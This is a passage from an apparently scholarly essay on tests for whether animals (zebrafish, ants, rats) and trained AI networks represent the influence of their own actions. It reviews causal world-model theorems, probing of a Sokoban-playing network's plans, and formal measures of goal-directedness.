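The range of behaviour also matters. In the experiments by Mu and colleagues, activating the glia suppresses swimming, which is roughly how a fish should respond when swimming is futile. But a fish that has lost only some of its influence should often do something else. Earlier work by Ahrens, the group's senior member, showed that larval zebrafish swim harder when each swim moves the scene less than usual. Raising the glial signal doesn't seem to imitate this partial loss. The signal resembles one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, since it both registers that swimming is failing and makes the fish stop. So it represents lost influence only in a narrow sense, like the thermostat's single bit.

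*Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* reports that when larvae 10 to 15 days old become immobile after electric shocks they can't escape, a brain region called the ventral habenula is unusually active. This might happen because the fish can't control the shocks, or just because the shocks hurt. The review also describes an experiment on people that distinguishes these explanations. One group could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while another group's button did nothing. When the noise later became escapable, the people whose button hadn't worked didn't try to stop it, but the other participants did. An equivalent experiment on fish would include a group that could end the shock by swimming.

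### The ant that fights for its queen

Biologists know quite a lot about the cues that might make Carey's ant fight.

Worker ants recognise nestmates largely by the mixture of waxy chemicals on their bodies. A worker that touches an ant with an unfamiliar mixture may threaten or bite it. In 2006 the biologist Colin Tanner reported that workers of *Formica xerophila*, a North American species, were more aggressive towards a competing species when in a group of nestmates than when alone.

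Honeypot ants in the deserts of the American Southwest hold long tournaments, in which workers from neighbouring colonies stand tall and drum on one another with their antennae, usually without injury. If one colony is much stronger, it may overrun the other, kill its queen and carry off its young. Charles Lumsden and Bert Hölldobler proposed in 1983 that workers might judge the colonies' relative strength from how many nestmates and opponents they meet.

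If they do, a worker could easily be wrong. Suppose that only a quarter of the ants at a tournament belong to its colony. A worker that met eight ants at random would meet at least four nestmates about 11 per cent of the time, and would conclude that the sides were equal or that its own was stronger. After 40 meetings, the chance of a mistake this large would be less than one in a thousand. This is one way to interpret Carey's question about how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle is. But that belief would be about the sizes of the two armies, and an ant could estimate those accurately without representing anything about what its own fighting would achieve.

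The presence of a queen also affects fighting. Robert Vander Meer and Leeanne Alonso (2002) studied fire ant colonies with a single queen. When they removed her, the workers soon stopped attacking fire ants from other colonies and merely inspected them. Groups that adopted a new queen became aggressive again. At first, this seems to support the idea that workers fight to protect their queen, since they stopped when they had no queen to protect.

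But the workers without a queen still attacked ants of other species. Vander Meer and Alonso suggest that the queen releases a chemical that makes workers more sensitive to small differences in smell between fire ant colonies. Without it, the workers no longer treat fire ants from other colonies as strangers, though they easily recognise a different species. On this account, the queen adjusts the workers' response much as the brain adjusts the gain of a stretch reflex, and nothing in the worker needs to represent her safety.

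Natural selection might favour workers that fight when they smell their queen and relax when they don't. Most workers leave no offspring, so a colony's genes spread mainly through its queen, and workers that drive off rival queens protect her reproduction. Once she is gone, a colony that attacked every strange queen couldn't adopt a replacement. But a worker could inherit this response without having any information about what its own fighting will do for its queen.

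An experimenter could look for such information by keeping queens behind mesh that lets their smell through. In some colonies the mesh would keep intruders out, so fighting would make no difference to the queen's safety. In others it would be wide enough for intruders to reach her unless workers stopped them. The workers would need time to find out which kind of colony they were in. If they fought equally hard in both, they would probably be responding to the queen's smell. If they fought less where she was safe, we would still have to rule out that they were responding to some other cue that intruders release near the queen. The experiment wouldn't work with workers that die in their first fight, because, like salmon that spawn only once, they can't learn from the outcome.

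### Ants on stilts

Ants are complex enough to represent some things. Desert ants of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* walk long distances over bare ground to look for food and then head straight home. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether these ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to food. They caught the ants at the food, lengthened the legs of some by gluing on pig bristles, shortened the legs of others by cutting them, and released both groups in a second channel.

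An ant that thinks it has reached its nest but can't find the entrance searches back and forth. Ants with normal legs did this after about 10 metres. The ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before searching, and the ants on stumps walked a little under 6. The researchers then returned the ants to the nest and let them make new journeys, out and back on the same altered legs. This time, all of them searched at about 10 metres.

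This looks like misrepresentation. The ants on stilts behaved as if they had walked 10 metres when they had walked 15, and using steps to measure distance would explain both the size and the direction of the mistake. An ant that only responded to cues near the nest would have searched in the same place whatever the length of its legs. As with the mouse's estimate of the ice, the content is somewhat indeterminate. The state might stand for the distance home or just the number of steps home, and both fit the results.

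On either reading, the ants lacked information about influence. Stilts made each step carry an ant about half as far again as before, so the number of steps that normally covered 10 metres now covered about 15. An ant with an up-to-date representation of how far a step would take it would have stopped after about two-thirds as many steps, but these ants took roughly the old number. Their later success doesn't show that they had learned about their new legs, because the outward journey had given them a new count to repeat. So the odometer represents distance, but it gets distance wrong because it doesn't track the influence of a step.

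The table compares the three animals on the four conditions for a representation of influence. "Untested" means none of the experiments described above tested the condition.

| Condition | Rat pressing for food | Glial signal in zebrafish | Ant fighting near its queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state varies with influence when the cues stay the same | Probably. Pressing falls when food is equally likely without it | Partly. Calcium rises when swims fail, but disappointment and lost influence haven't been separated | Untested |
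| Setting the state to different values changes the policy | Untested. Brain damage removes flexibility but doesn't set a new value | Yes. Activating the glia suppresses swimming | Untested. Removing the queen changes a cue |
| Changing the state alone has the same effect as a change in influence, wherever influence matters | Untested | Only for stopping. Other effects are untested | Untested |
| The state can be wrong and still guide the policy | Yes. Rats press a disconnected lever for food they want | Probably. A resting fish can't tell that swimming works again | Untested for fighting. The desert ant's odometer can be wrong about distance |

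## Trained networks and whether adapting well requires a model of influence

Looking for a representation of influence one species at a time is slow, and even in rats much of the evidence is indirect. Inferring the representation from performance would be quicker. Perhaps any system that copes well enough with changes in what its actions do must contain a state that represents those effects. If so, an experimenter could answer Carey's question about representations just by testing how well the system adapts.

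In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible follows a fixed rule from states to actions, and they count that rule as a model. The rule could be to take the same action in every state, so a heater that is always on could qualify.

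### Adapting to many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved the stronger result that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it has low regret after each of a large set of changes to that environment. Regret is how far an agent's average result falls short of the best achievable one.

The changes are interventions that set a variable or shift its value, and lotteries between such interventions. In the basic case, the agent knows which change has occurred. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether it will rain tomorrow and scores a point for being right. Rain has some probability *p* that we don't know. We tell her that a machine will make it rain with probability *q* and will otherwise leave the weather alone, so the chance of rain is now

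*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

A perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If she switches at *q* = 0.375, then *p* must be 0.2.

Next we tell her that we have also forced the air pressure down. If she now switches at *q* = 1/6, the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.4, so lowering the pressure makes rain more likely. If we instead tell her that we have pushed down a barometer's needle and she still switches at 0.375, the needle has no effect on rain, although the two are correlated. We can therefore infer which correlation is causal from her forecasts, without observing the weather.

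Richens and Everitt's procedure works in much the same way. It finds the lotteries at which the agent's best decision changes, and uses them to work out the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility. An agent with some regret changes its decision at slightly the wrong points, so the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak causal links. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

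The result holds for almost all environments in which some change would alter the best decision. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that makes the agent's reward more erratic without changing its average. A more practical limit is that the result applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The paper's example of an agent facing such demands is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment. She can't experiment by making random decisions there, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

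The most important assumption here is that the decision affects utility directly and not through the environment. A forecast, for example, doesn't change the weather. The theorem doesn't apply to the mouse on the ice, because the mouse gets cheese by changing its position. The theorem implies that a good enough forecaster knows what causes rain, but not that she knows how her own actions affect the world.

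In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) reports work with K. Mohan that relaxes this assumption. In his example, a computer controls a lawn sprinkler, much like Mr Jones. The month affects the rain, the rain and the sprinkler affect how wet the lawn is, and the computer is rewarded for a wet lawn and penalised for wasting water. This is closer to what we need, because a causal model of the lawn would have to include the sprinkler's effect on it. But the paper is a two-page summary of his thesis project and gives no proof. Ceriscioli also notes that how much of the causal model an observer can recover depends on the type of task, the agent's abilities and what the observer already knows.

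### Reaching many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. A goal can be a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a long repair or find an engineer. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its laws never change. The agent can get from any state to any other.

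Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose chance of achieving any goal up to a certain length is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other.

The method is easiest to see with the mouse on the ice, which moves the way it chose with probability 0.75. We assume that the mouse understands instructions and can always get back to the middle square. We offer it two bets on its next ten attempts to go right from there. It picks a bet with its first move, which doesn't count as an attempt. Moving left wins if at most *k* of the ten attempts succeed, and moving right wins if more than *k* do.

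| *k* | Chance that at most *k* succeed | Chance that more than *k* succeed | Better first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | Right |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Right |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Right |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Left |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Left |

A mouse that always takes the better bet switches at *k* = 8. Subtracting one half and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 7.5/10 = 0.75. This measures how slippery the ice is from the mouse's bets, without watching it slide. The estimate matches the true probability exactly, but that is partly luck. If the true probability were 0.60, the mouse would switch at 6 and the estimate would be 0.55. Bets on more attempts give better estimates.

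We could then use the same method to estimate how often the mouse lands on the right when it chooses left. The true value is 0.25. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.50, is the influence of the mouse's choice on where it ends up, so this theorem, unlike the one from 2024, concerns influence.

The mouse doesn't have to bet perfectly. If *N* is the number of attempts and δ is the largest fraction by which the mouse's chance of winning falls short of the best possible, the proof limits the error to

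√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ))).

If a mouse were half as likely to win as a perfect player on every bet, about 1,000 attempts would still reveal *p* to within about 0.02.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average shortfall and allows the agent to choose at random. At *k* = 8, a mouse that gives up 5 per cent of its best chance of winning takes the worse bet only about 7 per cent of the time. At *k* = 7, the bets are so close that it could take the worse one half the time for the same loss. Its choices are therefore informative only when one bet is clearly better. Nayebi also points out that the method recovers the effects of interventions, provided that choosing an action amounts to setting it by intervention, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Measuring influence as a difference between two interventions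 requires only their effects.

Reaching many goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to many changes. An agent that controls a room's heating might know exactly how each setting changes the temperature and the thermometer reading, without knowing that the temperature causes the reading. It could still reach any goal involving the two. But to cope with a broken thermometer, it would need to know that the temperature causes the reading and not the reverse.

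### Why one-step agents escape

Suppose we ask the mouse only to be in the right-hand square after its next move. It should go right if its chance of getting there is 0.75 by going right and 0.25 by going left, but also if the chances are 0.51 and 0.49. If its choice made no difference, it could still go right, since both moves would be equally good. So we can't infer either probability from seeing the mouse go right. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on any of these probabilities if all its goals concern the next step.

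This exception matters because it covers the original mouse, which chose once, and only the sign of (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) determined which way it should go. The mouse could adapt using only the jar of coloured beads, and so count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Such an agent therefore doesn't need a model of influence. The theorems apply to systems that are competent at a much wider range of tasks.

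### What an observer can compute

The main objection to using these theorems is that the model may exist only in the observer's calculations. Suppose someone who knows how slippery the ice is writes on a card, "If *k* is 7 or less, start by going right. Otherwise start by going left." A toy mouse that follows this card, and then keeps trying to go right from the middle, will place every bet on ten attempts correctly. The extraction procedure will return 0.75 for the toy, as it did for the mouse. But the toy bets correctly because the card's author knew the ice. Nothing in the toy represents how slippery the ice is, and the card would stay the same if the ice changed.

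A card that covered every goal of a given length could be enormous, so a network that handles all those goals probably doesn't store a separate answer for each. That is a reason to expect a shared internal model in practice, but it isn't part of the proof. The procedure needs only about *N* fairly simple goals to estimate one probability from *N* attempts, and a short card can cover those.

Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The conference version of Richens and Everitt's 2024 paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, calls the policy "functionally equivalent" to a causal model, whereas another version calls it "informationally equivalent". The second phrase is better because the card contains the information but doesn't work like a model.

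Their experiment leaves this gap open. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and had agents explore it with random actions. For goals of up to 50 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, not that a network trained without one will develop one.

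### What memory adds

The objection is weaker for systems that have to learn about their influence as they act. Suppose two floors look the same, but one usually moves the mouse the way it chose and the other usually moves it the opposite way. After sliding about on either floor and returning to the middle, the mouse sees the same thing. If it still makes the right choice on each floor, something inside it must differ between the two cases.

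Nayebi makes this argument precise for environments the agent can only partly observe. If an agent does well on average at bets about the outcomes of its actions, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 theorem to such environments and to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

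These results come closer to meeting the four-part test for a representation of influence. The mouse's entire memory, taken as one state, varies with influence while the cues stay the same, and it guides the mouse's choices. If we could copy the memory of a mouse on the reversing floor into a mouse on the ordinary floor, the second mouse would act as if its own floor reversed its moves. If the second mouse could already handle the reversing floor well wherever the cheese was, it would choose as though it were on that floor, whichever side smelled of cheese. The jar of beads failed here because the toy handled only one arrangement of the cheese. The memory can also be wrong, since a few unlucky slips could make one floor seem like the other.

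So a system that learns from experience alone to use its influence well in many circumstances contains a representation of influence, if we count its whole memory as one. But that memory might be a recording of everything that has happened, which the mouse consults before each move. The argument doesn't show whether any smaller part of the memory represents the slipperiness of the floor. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

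### Reading a network's plans

To find such a part, researchers have to look inside the network. In one early success, they could read the positions of the pieces in the board game Othello from the internal activity of a network trained to predict legal moves. When they altered that activity, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. But this represents only the current state of the board, and a representation of influence has to include what an action would do.

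*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, a case closer to influence. In the version used, the player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps of play. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure, but it had a memory and went through three rounds of computation before each move.

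The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict that this would never happen. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Probes that used the network's activity did far better than similar probes that used only the board. The network had therefore computed information about its future moves and their effects that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board.

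When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games an obvious route appeared first, then was replaced by a longer one when it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows became better predictions of what it would do.

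### Changing the plans

So far, the results show only that an observer can read this information. To test whether the network used it, Bush and colleagues changed it. They designed 25 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 levels. They made another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route. When they left the information unchanged, the network took the short route.

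The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. They tested each of the network's three layers separately.

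| Route and layer changed | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player's route, layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's route, layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's route, layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, layer 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route, layer 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route, layer 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave erratic results, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the player's route, but the probe's patterns still did better in every layer. The evidence is weakest for the box's route in the first layer. The researchers also had to add the "never" patterns at every step, so we can't tell how long the network would have kept to the plan by itself.

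Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that experiments like this can be circular. If we expect an agent to respond sensibly when we alter its model of the world, we may be assuming that it has a causal model to begin with. The warning doesn't apply to Bush and colleagues' experiment, because they measured the response instead of assuming it. The network could have ignored the probe's patterns or failed to solve the level.

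### Plans and influence

The Sokoban network clearly meets one condition of the four-part test, since changing these states changes what it does. It isn't clear that the states represent influence. A prediction that a box will move right off a square depends both on what pushing does and on what the network will do. When the researchers add "never" to the short route, that might represent that the route won't work, or only that the network won't take it. The network would take the long route in either case.

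These states look more like a plan, which is closer to a directive state than a descriptive one. They meet Ward's requirement for directive representations fairly well, because the network can get a box to the same place by different movements, depending on where the player and the walls are. A plan could still depend on a representation of influence elsewhere in the network, such as a state that registers whether a push in a given direction would move a box. Someone could test this by looking for that state, changing it without changing the board, and checking whether the network stopped forming plans that relied on such a push.

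The network's states can also be wrong. Its plans sometimes lacked a necessary arrow or ran through a blocked route. But the network often corrected a plan before acting on it, so not every error is evidence that a mistaken state guided its behaviour.

The experiment didn't test whether any state varies with influence when the cues stay the same, because the rules of Sokoban never changed. The researchers showed that the network adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, but these changes were visible in its input. If they had invisibly changed a rule, so that each push moved a box two squares, the network might have kept planning for the old rules, because its training had never required it to learn new ones during a game.

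A network like the one that learned to play new bandits while its weights were frozen would be a better subject, because it has to learn the effects of its choices by trying them. An experimenter could look for a state in the network that tracks how often a particular arm gives a reward, change that state halfway through play, and see whether the network's choices change as they would if the arm's reward rate had changed.

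## Tests based on prediction and on reading states as beliefs

Finding a state inside a network that tracks how often an arm gives a reward requires access to the network's activity and a good guess about what to change. Other researchers have proposed tests that require less. Some measure how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a particular goal predicts what it does. Others check whether an observer can consistently read the system's internal states as beliefs. Neither kind of test requires sorting variables into mechanisms and object-level variables.

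Both approaches draw on Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we instead predict behaviour from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Dennett thought the intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that the agent usually acts to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is shorter than the huge list of numbers in a mechanical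 description. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

The observer starts by giving agents and devices equal odds. After watching the system, the observer calculates

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the behaviour, and *D* is the same average for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move. Their agents have the goal of reaching one of the balloons but sometimes make mistakes. The table gives the surprise of each family of descriptions, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the behaviour. Lower is better, and a surprise lower by one means that the family assigned the behaviour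 2.7 times the probability.

| What the triangle did | Surprise, devices | Surprise, agents | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

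In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal gave a surprise of 92.1, against 64.5 for describing it as a device. When the researchers allowed the agent to change goals, its surprise for the same path fell to 30.3, making the agent description the better fit. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective, since it depends on what the observer knows and which descriptions the observer considers.

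The result also depends on which devices are included. If they include every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, then one of them takes any goal and works out the best actions. Describing a system as an agent can then improve on describing it as a device by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that program.

### One choice and one rock

We can use the formulas in *Agents and Devices* to quantify Kenton and colleagues' two criticisms of its test, that it may classify a rock blocking a pipe as an agent and that it handles very small choices poorly.

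The mouse on the ice sees nothing before it moves, and it always goes right. Suppose the observer considers two goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it. Both families of descriptions average over every possible error rate, and after *n* trials each gives this record a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). "It goes right" and "it wants the cheese" therefore explain the record equally well, and the observer remains at 50 per cent however many trials there are.

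The result changes if the mouse can see the cheese and follows it. Suppose there are 20 trials, with the cheese on each side ten times. If the mouse is a device, it needs one rule for cheese on the left and another for cheese on the right, so the probability of the record is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. If the mouse is an agent, a single goal covers both cases and the probability of the record is 1/21. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore rises to 85 per cent. Watching the system in more situations thus answers the complaint about small choices, and until then 50 per cent is a reasonable answer.

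Suppose the rock could be any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. The device descriptions give its actual size a probability of 1/10. If blocking the pipe is the only goal the observer considers, the agent descriptions give that size a probability of 1/2, and the probability that the rock is an agent is 0.83. But if the observer considers ten goals, one for each size, the agent descriptions also give it 1/10, and the probability that the rock is an agent falls to 0.50. The higher figure comes from picking the goal after seeing the rock, which is the mistake we made when we labelled the warming rock's states to match a lamp. An observer who also saw the rock next to pipes of other widths would find that a device description that ignores the pipe predicts the rock's size far better than the goal of blocking the pipe does.

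### Goals in a world of cells

Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified a system with inputs and outputs. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does not make this assumption. His aim was to formalize an ethical theory, preference utilitarianism, according to which we should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has any. Applying this theory to a purely physical world requires a way to identify what has preferences and what those preferences are.

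His worlds are cellular automata, like the Game of Life. A structure is a particular pattern of values in a finite set of cells. For every structure *s* and every possible goal *u*, he uses Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*).

Here P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal *u* would have picked that structure, and P(*u*) is higher for goals that are simpler to describe.

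One of these terms counts against goals that nearly any structure would achieve, and the other counts against goals tailored to fit the structure. Suppose ten structures could occupy a patch of cells. All ten increase the disorder of the world equally, but only the actual one keeps a nearby block of cells black. A chooser who wanted disorder would have picked this structure one time in ten, while a chooser who wanted the black block would certainly have picked it. If the two goals are equally simple, the black block is ten times as likely to be the goal. But if the black block takes five more binary digits to describe, its prior probability is 32 times lower, and its share of the probability between the two goals falls to about 24 per cent.

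Oesterheld admits that a structure's "true intentions" do not really exist in such a world, so he treats *u* as the goal of an imagined entity that chose the structure. Kenton and colleagues also consider the thermostat's designer, but Oesterheld's chooser is hypothetical. So a thermostat that came together by chance in a scrapyard gets the same goals as one from a factory, and a rock that fits a pipe by accident gets the same goals as one a plumber picked.

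He partly answers this when discussing how we might study a strange organism. He suggests putting it into different environments and checking which quantities it increases in all of them. If P(*s* | *u*) reflected performance in many environments, there would be much less reason to say that the rock wants blocked pipes. The formula doesn't specify how to measure that performance. It also gives every structure some distribution over goals, and relies on meaningless structures mostly getting the goal of not caring what happens.

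### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, instead of a probability. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

To calculate it, we need to know what a goal predicts. A mouse that wants cheese might be good or bad at getting it, so they consider every possible level of success. For each level they use the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other way, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. The score compares the best of these policies with a uniformly random one:

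score = average of ln P(choice | best model) − average of ln P(choice | random).

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best model also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The first average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Score |
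| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, also scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the goal of getting cheese doesn't help predict it.

The last two rows may seem odd because a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither result is likely to be an accident, and that anyone who dislikes the equal scores can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

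The score also stays the same if the value of cheese is doubled. If a system's choices can't affect a goal, its score for that goal is zero, so the score takes influence into account. The maximum for a single choice is the logarithm of the number of options, and the maxima for several choices add up. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. One choice between two options can provide only a little evidence, which is a good answer to Kenton and colleagues' complaint about small choices.

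We don't need to know the goal in advance, because we can search for the one that predicts best. The researchers tried both versions on a grid of four rows and ten columns, with the goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The scores fell as the agent chose at random more often. When the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the actual goal fell, because succeeding was less impressive. The score for the best-predicting goal remained high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

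The rock is a harder case for this measure. If the rock has ten possible sizes and only one blocks the pipe, it scores ln 10 = 2.30 for blocking the pipe, more than three times the score of a mouse that always finds the cheese. The mouse on the ice poses a similar problem. It scores 0.69 because it always goes right, which is the best choice. If someone secretly moves the cheese, the mouse still goes right and still scores 0.69, even though right is now the worst choice.

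MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by calculating the score across interventions, as Kenton and colleagues' definition would require, but they leave this to future work. If we place the rock next to ten pipes, each of which needs a different size, it fits one of them, just as a size picked at random would on average. Its score is then zero, while a plumber who always picks the right rock scores 2.30. A mouse that always goes right, whichever side usually has the cheese, would also score zero across both arrangements. But the experimenter now has to decide which conditions to vary and give the mouse time to find out about them, so the test no longer avoids much of the work of identifying mechanisms.

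Unlike Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the measure also can't separate goals from means. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the square where the mouse ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system seems at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. So the mouse seems to want the right-hand square at least as much as it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal before the long-term outcome occurs.

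A thermostat scores the maximum for keeping the room near 19 degrees. If someone rewires the heater, the thermostat still scores the maximum, but for the wrong reason, like the mouse that avoids cheese. The measure depends only on behaviour, so it can't show whether anything in the thermostat represents what the heater does.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) describes when a machine can be interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which someone has to choose actions with only indirect evidence about the state of the world. An observer assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states. The assignment is consistent if the belief changes by Bayes' rule whenever the machine receives an input. If the machine's outputs are also the best ones given those beliefs and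 some goal, Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the interpretation together an agent.

The state of their example machine is a number *m* between 0 and 1. At each step it receives input 1 or input 2. It gives output 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. When it is giving output 2 and receives input 2, its new state is

12 / (40 − 5*m*) − 0.2.

If *m* starts at 0.5, one such input lowers it to 0.12 and another lowers it to about 0.105, at which point the output changes to 1.

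So far this is only arithmetic. Biehl and Virgo interpret *m* as the probability that a hidden world is in condition A and not condition B. In their model of this world, when the machine gives output 2, condition A continues with probability 0.5 and condition B turns into A with probability 0.4. Input 2 then arrives with probability 0.1 in condition A and 0.6 in condition B. A reasoner who starts at 0.5 should first move to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. After input 2, Bayes' rule gives

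(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12,

which is where the machine went. If it had gone to 0.3 instead, this interpretation would have failed. Biehl and Virgo take the rule for the outputs from a solution that Edward Sondik published in 1978.

Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine, so the hidden world doesn't have to exist and the beliefs can be completely false. This is sensible in one way, because a person with false beliefs is still an agent. But it makes the method a poor test for representations of influence, as the thermostat shows.

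Suppose a thermostat's state is its last reading, cold or warm, and we interpret this as certainty that the room is cold or warm. In our model, a cold room becomes warm nine times in ten with the heater on and one time in ten with it off, and a warm room stays warm nine times in ten either way. The goal is to maximize a score that gains 1 point for each period in which the room is warm and loses 0.2 for each period of heating. If later periods count nearly as much as the present one, the best policy is to heat the room only when it is cold. The thermostat does this, so it passes the test.

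If someone now rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still passes with the same beliefs and goal. On this interpretation, it believes that turning on the heater warms the room, but that belief is only in the model the observer supplied. No state of the thermostat would change if the belief were false. Biehl and Virgo note that a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a hidden world. The four-part test for a representation of influence excludes such cases because it requires a state that varies with the actual influence.

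The method is also too strict in requiring exact updating by Bayes' rule. A mouse's running estimate of how slippery the ice is would count as a belief about the ice only if every change in the estimate followed that rule. But a rock passes, because we can treat it as a machine with one state and one output, whose single belief never changes and whose goal is to be as it is. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo don't consider how the system came to exist, so the rock passes whether or not a plumber chose it.

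### Attributing beliefs from behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute beliefs and goals to a system's behaviour as a whole, without looking at its internal states. They assume that the observer knows what the system would do after any series of inputs, not only what it has done. The observer then looks for an imaginary environment, with an event in it that counts as success, in which no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

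One of their results concerns how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose that cheese is behind the left door with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.4, and a toy mouse can open one door at a time but can't tell whether it has found anything. Opening the left door and then the right one guarantees success. After the first door, the toy has learned nothing, so by ordinary Bayes' rule it should still favour the left door and open it again. Opening the right door instead makes sense if we say that the toy now believes the cheese is on the right, a belief we get by assuming that the first attempt failed.

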